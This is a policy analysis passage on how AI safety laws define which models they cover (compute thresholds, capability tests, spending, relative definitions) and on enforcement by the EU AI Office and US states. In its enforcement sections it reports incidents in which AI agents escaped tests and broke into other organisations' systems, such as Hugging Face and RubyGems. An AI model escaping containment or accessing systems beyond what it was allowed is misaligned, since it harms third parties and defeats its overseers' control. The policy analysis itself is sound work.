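The state laws do not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, but they do cover a harmless one trained with slightly more. Risk rises gradually and a legal duty has to start somewhere, so any other trigger would also lead to mistakes, and drafters can only choose which ones to accept.

Bommasani and colleagues sort triggers by what they measure: the developer (such as its head count), the resources used to make the model (including compute), the finished model (such as its test results) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). They recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A rule meant to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees, while a rule against cyberattacks can use tests of hacking ability. The drafter then has to check when the figure can be known, how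 hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Commenting on an earlier version in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) would also check how closely the figure tracks risk, how easily companies can get around it, how clearly they can predict whether the rule covers them, and how well it will hold up over time.

Four common triggers compare roughly like this:

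| Trigger | When the developer knows | Who else can check | What it wrongly includes | What it misses | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Whoever runs the data centre | Large models without dangerous skills | Small models with dangerous skills | Fast |
| Tested capability | After training | Anyone with access to the model and the test | Models that score well but could do little harm in practice | Skills that the test fails to bring out | Slowly, if the test stays hard enough |
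| Company's AI spending | When it sets its budget | Its auditors | Big spenders with harmless models | Small developers with dangerous models | Fairly slowly |
| Number of users | After release | Companies that host the model | Popular, harmless models | Models that a company uses only internally | Slowly |

### Counting compute

Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a compute threshold can trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting the partly trained model from theft. Tests of the finished model come too late to trigger these duties. Most developers will also know whether they are above or below the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo point out that models often differ in compute by orders of magnitude, and a developer using 10^24 operations can tell without legal advice that it is below a threshold of 10^26.

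Compute estimates can be too imprecise to show whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, a regulator doubts a developer's figure, and the data centre's records show 70 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the total is 1.0 × 10^26, but the useful speed depends on how busy the engineers kept the chips. At 3 × 10^14 the total is only 7.6 × 10^25, and at 5 × 10^14 it is 1.3 × 10^26. The regulator would need the developer's own logs to determine which total is right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold and a since-revoked American one both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

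The parties could also disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several problems. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point. If a run of 9 × 10^25 operations has to repeat 15% of its work, counting the repeated work raises the total to 1.04 × 10^26 and puts the run over the threshold. A model that keeps learning from its users may never finish training, so its total would keep growing. And if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, somebody has to decide whether a small model built on that design is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could answer all these questions, but two states might answer them differently.

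*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Even a perfect count of compute would therefore measure risk only indirectly, and rules built on several layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the same institute, describes how this happened to American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the controls covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised the limit to 85,000 million.

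A fixed compute threshold for AI models can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross it, so it starts to cover models that are far from the frontier. It also starts to miss capable models, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. The article's example is a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a model that has it will be far below the states' threshold.

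Capability also comes increasingly from computation at the time of use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. OpenAI released o3-mini a few months later. It matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it was unlikely to have reached 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that can try repeatedly and reason at length. Laws can count later training, as the state laws do, but computation at the time of use is harder to include because it depends on the customer. The same model could be covered when a bank lets it reason all night but not when a student wants an answer in ten seconds.

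Arnold and Bernardo defend the use of training compute against part of this criticism. They argue that, for any given amount of thinking time, a model trained with more compute still tends to do better. If so, training compute remains a good way to identify the leading models, even though the threshold gradually stops corresponding to a particular level of danger.

### Turning a test result into a legal fact

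A law could test what a model can do instead of relying on compute or company size. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their own capability thresholds, which trigger stronger security and limits on release. But a company can tighten its security when it only suspects that a model is near a threshold, while a state must be able to show that the model was over it before it can fine the company.

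Other laws do rely on tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite an American law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any part that a child can reach, which laboratories can check. Unlike the amount of lead in a toy, a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that the tester provides. A law that relied on such scores would therefore have to specify all of these, along with the tasks, the pass mark and the treatment of uncertain results. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how anyone could verify it.

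Suppose a law imposes duties on any model that can carry out at least 50% of a certain class of cyberattacks. The regulator draws 100 tasks at random from that class, and a model completes 54 of them. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) = 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%, so the regulator has not shown that the law covers it.

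The law could take the score at face value, so that 50 successes are enough. It could instead put the burden of proof on the regulator, and cover a model only if the whole range lies above 50%, which takes 60 successes. Or it could put the burden on the developer, and cover a model unless the whole range lies below 50%, in which case 41 successes are enough. For models near the line, the choice largely decides the outcome:

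| True success rate | Should the law cover it? | Chance of coverage at face value | With the burden on the regulator | With the burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 3% | Under 1% | 46% |
| 45% | No | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| 55% | Yes | 87% | 18% | Over 99% |
| 60% | Yes | 98% | 54% | Over 99% |

Lengthening the test to 600 tasks shrinks the margin of error to 4 points, so a score of 54% is just enough to satisfy the strictest rule. But adding tasks will not settle a disagreement about the test conditions. The same model might complete 45% of the tasks with an hour for each and 60% with a day for each. Both figures are correct, but if the law specifies an hour, the result will underestimate what a criminal who takes longer could do with the model.

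Who runs the test also matters. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, outsiders may not be able to tell a company that is out of scope from one that is ignoring the law. Bommasani and colleagues mention earlier AI rules in New York that had this problem. Independent testers are more credible but can still face pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

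A company that contests its capability test result will want to see the tasks, and may argue that many of them are unrelated to real attacks. But the regulator has good reason to keep the tasks secret, because developers could train on published ones and make the test unreliable. A court could let an independent expert examine the tasks in confidence. This would take longer than reading a compute log, but it is not unusual for courts to handle secret evidence.

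Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that if finding a dangerous capability triggers the duties, a developer is better off not looking for one. That would be particularly harmful now, when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. The objection is much weaker if another trigger, such as compute, requires the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, although a reluctant developer could still do so half-heartedly.

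A law could also base its trigger on a direct measure of risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that this would have the advantage of letting the law exclude highly capable models that are demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, because it also depends on who uses a model and what protections surround it.

### Regulating the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that duties depend mostly on the company rather than on the individual model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole.

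One argument for regulating AI developers as companies is that they resemble banks. What a drug maker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous, so the law can regulate medicines one by one. But a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. Some of the dangers of frontier AI likewise have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal the methods for training powerful models, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check.

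This approach would also make it legally irrelevant whether a modified model is a new model or an update, which California leaves developers to decide. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report big decisions in between.

Spending is easier to check than capability, but a statute still has to define it. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and uses them for research half the time. Its research spending on chips this year could be $3 billion (the full price), $600 million (one year's share of the price) or $300 million (half of that share, for research). If the threshold is between $600 million and $3 billion, only the full price exceeds it. If the statute specifies one of these methods, accountants can apply it with little argument.

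Deciding which research counts is harder. The sample definition refers to work on models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This has some of the vagueness of a capability test, though OpenAI is unlikely to argue that its research falls outside the definition. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long experience of looking through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

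The main objection to using company size as a trigger is that small developers can build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models. They add that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look fairly small by head count, and that a general measure of size might cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger mostly avoids that last problem because it counts only spending on AI. California and New York avoid it by combining a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, although a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue then has only the lighter duties.

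Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would continue to pose risks of their own. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They think strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A spending trigger therefore suits a law about how leading companies run themselves, but is a poor fit for a law against AI-assisted biological weapons, because a weapon would be just as deadly if the model came from a company of 50 people.

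### Definitions that move with the frontier

Some definitions compare each model with the best ones available, so the threshold doesn't need repeated updates. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative but sets no time limit.

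If a definition covers models within a year of the frontier, the number it covers depends on the pace of progress. If the best model scored 60 on a set of tests a year ago and the best now scores 80, every model between 60 and 80 is within a year of the frontier, and there could be dozens. If the best now scores 62, there may be only two or three. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They use the definition to discuss auditing, and note that regulators more often choose compute, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer and predict.

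Using a relative definition as a legal trigger would make it hard for companies to plan. A developer whose model scores 65 will leave the law's scope when the best score from a year earlier passes 65, and that depends entirely on its rivals. Planning is even harder if the best model is a secret one used only internally, because other developers can't tell where the frontier is. The Forum's version avoids the secrecy problem by comparing models only with those already in wide use.

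A relative definition also releases models from duties while they are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so 13 months later. The time limit makes more sense if the law is meant to deal with unknown risks, because regulators learn about a model as people use it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the country and treats any other substance as new. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of models that it understands. Models would then leave the frontier category once officials knew enough about them, although officials would have to decide how much knowledge is enough.

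General measures of performance also miss specialized models. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

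### A cheap screen and a closer test

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law should not rely on compute alone, and that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Arnold and Bernardo suggest using capability tests for that second step. A developer above the compute line would at first only have to notify the regulator and have the model tested, and more demanding duties would follow if the model failed.

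Whether a model must meet both tests or only one makes a large difference to which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, switched from *or* to *and* as it went through the legislature. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. This guarded against missing efficient future models. The final version dropped the performance test and, to avoid covering cheap models, applied only to those that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train.

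Suppose 20 of 300 models are dangerous. A compute screen picks out 60 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Regardless of model size, a capability test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

| Design | Tests needed | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Capability test for every model | 300 | 16 | 4 | 56 |
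| Above the compute line *and* flagged by the test | 60 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Above the compute line *or* flagged by the test | 240 | 19 | 1 | 92 |

The "and" design exempts most of the harmless models and requires only 60 tests. However, it misses more dangerous models than either test would alone, because the five that the screen misses never get the capability test. The "or" design misses only one dangerous model, but it requires 240 tests and covers ten times as many harmless models. A regulator could get some of the benefit of both by using "and" for most models and keeping a power to examine suspicious models that fall below the threshold.

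An exemption process can correct for rules that cover too many models. Arnold and Bernardo suggest releasing a model from some duties if it has not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or if people have stopped using it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable officials could grant exemptions quickly. Both ideas give companies a reason to supply evidence, but also to present their models as harmless. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds this incentive to understate risk throughout the Act, since duties grow with the assessed risk.

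### How wide to draw the line

One argument for wider coverage is the possible size of the harm. A law that misses one model capable of helping with a pandemic weapon has failed at its main task, even if it covers every other model. New technology can also make a narrow definition useless. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 1992 American law on home recording, which was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. Congress wrote the law around digital tape recorders, and its definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device.

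Advocates of narrower coverage worry about the burden of regulating extra cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that an outdated compute threshold would cover more and more companies, divert a regulator with little technical expertise from the most serious risks, and discourage innovation in the wider economy. Brundage and colleagues expect that some start-ups would abandon products if they needed an audit to launch them. Too broad a definition can also make a law unworkable. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but the legislature had to repeal it and start again because its definition of an autonomous vehicle technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance.

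How broad a definition should be depends on how burdensome the duty is. In the example above, changing "and" to "or" covers an additional seven dangerous models and 83 harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the broader law is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does at least 12 times as much damage as burdening a harmless one. That is easy to believe if the duty is a short registration form, but less obvious if it is a full audit before every release. Arnold and Bernardo would therefore write several definitions into one law, so that small developers might have to report certain facts without running the same evaluations as large ones.

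### Changing the trigger

Since every one of these triggers will date, Arnold and Bernardo consider updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law. There are four main ways to do it. The grades in this table are rough judgements:

| Route | Speed | Certainty for companies | Risk of arbitrary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Often years | High between amendments | Low |
| Agency rule | Months to years, or days in an emergency | Fairly high unless a court overturns it | Moderate |
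| Delegated act by the European Commission | Probably months | High | Low to moderate |
| Designation of a single model | Potentially weeks | Low until the decision | High |

Legislation is the hardest to challenge in court and the slowest to change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The EU had amended it by 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Two years is quick for legislation, but Ansari's paper on hardware reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in two years.

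An American federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and a White House review can add months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports to China with a rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced.

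Agencies' definitions have also become easier to challenge in court. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term "small electric motors" in an energy law covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under the doctrine of the time. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, so a court would now choose the reading it found more faithful to the law. An agency that had to interpret "frontier model" could therefore lose even if its reading was reasonable, unless Congress had clearly told it to define the term.

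A delegated act avoids reopening the whole AI Act, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. Ansari notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updating its compute threshold, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. If frontier compute doubles every six months, this tenfold increase would offset about 20 months of growth.

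A regulator can designate a single dangerous model without changing the rule for everyone else. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model, and one criterion for designation is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A provider could still dispute the designation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the AI Act as requiring that a model both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. If courts agree, the Commission will have to prove the systemic risk as well as the capabilities.

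Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that officials could evaluate every general-purpose model, and expects the compute threshold to act as the real cutoff although it is formally only a presumption. Designation would then depend on officials' general sense of which companies matter. That may work while a handful of well-known companies lead the field. If many more catch up, the Commission could designate a famous company's model and overlook an equally capable one from a little-known company.

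Arnold and Bernardo recommend several ways for the law to limit officials' discretion. It can set dates for regular reviews, specify the evidence officials must consider, and state its purpose in a way that restricts later changes. For example, it could let officials add only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also favours regular reviews, but warns that agencies often treat them as a formality.

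Bommasani and colleagues add that officials should be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold. American officials raised the supercomputer limit six times between 1994 and 2000. But by the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on the speed of a single machine could work. The government still kept the old metric until 2006.

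## What a regulator needs to enforce an AI safety law

A law's trigger determines which companies have duties under it. To check whether those companies comply, a regulator needs staff, technical skill, access to the models, legal powers, money and the freedom to choose its cases. Plenty of one often can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a regulator with many lawyers but no engineers can't measure how well a model hacks, and even a large team of engineers can't do so if the company won't let them use the model.

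### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the new powers by article. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models and demand access to them (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is lower than the GDPR's 4%, but a company with a turnover of €20 billion could still be fined up to €600 million.

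The Office can also take a model off the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman mentioned this option in public after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Withdrawal is a severe sanction for a company that sells the model, but it has less effect if the company has already replaced it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points out that a provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

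### 36 people or 140

Reports of the AI Office's size seem inconsistent. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit.

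The staff figures differ mostly because they count different groups. The Office has six units, some of which promote research and innovation, so the 140 include many people who don't work on supervision. The figures of 36 and 40-odd probably refer to the same unit, and a few departures or a different way of counting contract staff could explain the difference. Both leave out some enforcement staff, because a separate compliance unit also works on investigations.

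The EU's AI Office has been slow to grow. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), it was supposed to have 140 staff when it opened in June 2024. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that more than a year later it had about 125. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says that the Office is now adding 38 people to monitor companies. Forkast describes plans to recruit 40 contract staff, probably for the same posts, and expects a total of about 165. That total seems to be based on the old count of 125, since starting from 140 would give about 180.

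Some outsiders want the EU AI Office to have more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units.

### Skill and money

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, and their skill matters even when a company cooperates fully. If a developer hands over 300 pages of test results, an official has to notice when the testers gave the model too little time to show what it could do.

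A regulator needs technical experts, who are expensive to hire. Transformer found the EU's AI Office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring takes months, and recruits have to be EU citizens. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office.

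The same Transformer article puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, which would pay for only 46 engineers at a million euros each. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, began with £100 million. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. However, it has no AI law to enforce and can't fine anyone. The EU is short of testers, even though it can impose enormous fines.

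### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked leading developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

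The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This is a sensible way to choose cases. A missing summary, like a cookie banner with no reject button, is visible from outside the company, so the Office needed almost no resources to detect it. If a company doesn't answer informal questions, the Commission can ask them again in a form that exposes the company to a fine.

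Virkkunen said the Commission sent no safety questions to some providers because it had already been talking closely with them. That may well be a good reason, but the Commission didn't name the companies it did question, so outsiders can't check whether it treated similar companies alike.

In October the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

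Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A case opened in January 2027 would reach a decision in February 2028 if it took as long as the Digital Markets Act cases against Apple and Meta, or around the end of 2028 if it took as long as the Digital Services Act case against X. The companies will probably have replaced the models several times by then.

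Detecting violations is still a problem, even with a small number of companies to oversee. Soares notes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The AI Office has opened a channel for anonymous whistleblowers, which may help. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, goes further and calls for the capacity to check companies' own declarations, for example about compute and test results.

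### Models that nobody has released

It is also unclear whether the Office's powers cover the incidents it is asking about. The agents broke into other organisations during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that called this a murky area for enforcement.

The Commission holds that providers of advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On that reading, a badly contained test is a failure of risk assessment even if the model wasn't yet for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. The Commission's argument is probably stronger if some version of the tested model was already on the market than if the model was a prototype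 that the company never released.

Everybody agrees that the Act is meant to cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is vague about which of their activities it covers, and a regulator couldn't settle that by hiring more staff. The two companies therefore have a reasonable argument that the law doesn't apply, and they can afford to take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Staff per company

The AI Office has far more staff per company than any data protection authority, but the exact ratio depends on which staff and companies one counts.

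To calculate staff per company for the AI Office, the table uses either the 40 people in the safety unit or the 140 in the whole Office. The number of covered companies is uncertain. About 30 received requests, but that is a low estimate because some providers received none. Any company that offers a model trained with more than 10^23 operations in the EU may be a provider, so the table also shows a guess of 300.

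The six data protection authorities whose 2022 corrective decisions appear earlier had 2,072 staff between them. They include the authorities of Germany, France, Spain and Poland. If the other 21 member states together had the same number, which is probably an overestimate, the total was about 4,100. The table uses the earlier figure of 32.6 million for the number of companies.

| Staff counted | Companies | Staff per company | Companies per member of staff |
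|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit (40) | 30 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| AI Office, safety unit (40) | 300 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Whole AI Office (140) | 30 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Data protection authorities (4,100) | 32.6 million | 0.00013 | 8,000 |

The safety unit therefore has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many staff per company as the data protection authorities. This gap is so large that it would remain after almost any correction to the assumptions.

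The 1,000-fold difference overstates how much better equipped the AI Office is than the data protection authorities, because most of the 32.6 million companies never cause a case. The authorities received somewhat over 100,000 complaints a year, or about 25 per employee, a heavy load but one that staff could conceivably handle. Many of those complaints were also simple, while the AI Office has no easy way to find out whether a frontier model is safe.

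Suppose a proper evaluation of one model takes six people three months. The safety unit's 40 people could complete at most 26 evaluations a year if they did nothing else, and 13 if they spent half their time on them. If ten companies each release four important models a year, the unit could evaluate about a third of them at half time. This estimate also doesn't account for a company's ability to dispute the regulator's reading of the law. A frontier developer can assign more engineers and lawyers to a single case than the Office employs in total, whereas a dentist who has lost some patient files will probably accept the regulator's account of what the law requires.

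The Office does have more freedom to decide what to work on first, an advantage the ratio doesn't capture. Officials have to take complaints about AI systems into account, but that duty is much weaker than the one in the GDPR. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Office was expected to begin with priorities such as safety and security. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints against its provider, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), so they will also have some influence on the Office's priorities.

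Political pressure can take away discretion that the law gives a regulator. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, wants the Commission to give the AI Office "political backing" as well as resources. The EU's leaders worry about falling behind economically, and large European fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump.

### The rules that the EU postponed

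The EU's AI Act contains both narrow and broad rules. Its duties for general-purpose models concern a fairly small number of companies, and the Commission could enforce them on schedule. Its duties for high-risk systems concern many more companies, including those that make or use AI for hiring. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June Parliament voted for a package of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

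National governments were also late. They were required to set up a single contact point for supervising the market by August 2025, but Gao reports that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026.

Some of this is good evidence that breadth delays enforcement. High-risk rules that cover machines, medical devices and recruitment software need technical standards for all of them, and every member state needs officials who understand those fields. The official reason for the postponement was to allow time to prepare the standards and support measures. For general-purpose models, experts could write a single code of practice, and the Commission could enforce it without waiting for 27 governments.

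According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act down, and those fears would have existed under a narrower law too. Designating a contact point isn't much work, so a government that was seven months late had presumably not treated it as urgent.

The difficulty of a duty seems to matter at least as much as the number of companies that have it. The best evidence is another part of the same Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to make it clear when someone is talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. These rules cover a very large number of businesses, yet the EU brought them in on time, apart from a four-month grace period for marking the output of systems already on sale. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine is easy to understand and cheap to do, while assessing a recruitment system for risk takes much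 more work.

Legislators treated breadth as part of the problem. Besides changing the dates, they narrowed the term "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance doesn't bring a product under the high-risk rules if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. They also removed overlapping requirements for machinery.

### A wider remit for the AI Office

The AI Omnibus narrowed some of the Act's rules but expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. The Office was already responsible for AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. It is now exclusively responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model by any company in the same corporate group as the model's developer, with exceptions for sectors that another regulator already supervises. It has the powers of a national market regulator over these systems, including on-site inspections.

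Moving oversight of these products to Brussels should make enforcement more consistent. A company that runs a chatbot on its sister company's model will deal with one regulator that also knows the model, instead of up to 27 regulators. But officials may spend time on a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is a chatbot when they could have spent it on a dangerous model. The Office will have more products to supervise, even if the number of companies hardly grows, and its complaint tool is open to the public.

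This is an imperfect test of how a wider scope affects enforcement, because the Office's resources are changing too. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate staff and money, and the Office was recruiting at the same time. If the safety unit's work on frontier models slows down anyway, the wider remit will be an obvious possible cause.

### Two states and their attorneys general

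California and New York have fewer companies to supervise and weaker tools. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, but only the Attorney General can sue them for breaking SB 53. In New York, the Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act and has created a unit to do so, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles oversight. New York also charges large developers a fee. SB 53 has no equivalent, so enforcement in California has to compete for resources with the Attorney General's other work.

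Neither statute sets a staffing level. With five to eight large developers to watch, a team of four would have at least one person for every two companies. But neither statute gives the state the EU's power to demand a model and test it, so state officials will mostly check whether a developer has published a safety framework and followed it. Publication is easy to check, but outsiders will mainly rely on incident reports, lawsuits and employees who come forward to learn whether a developer followed its framework.

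| Enforcer | Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California Attorney General | SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York Attorney General | RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to finish certain tests before every release, and waiting a month for them would cost it $50 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, a fine of $1 million would not make the company wait. More enforcement staff can't fix this, because they can only make an inadequate fine more likely. The laws may still have some effect, because a court might count several violations and bad publicity could cost far more than the fine.

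A Senate bill from September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow much larger penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, a single violation would cost the developer its $50 million after 200 days.

### The Federal Trade Commission's broad power

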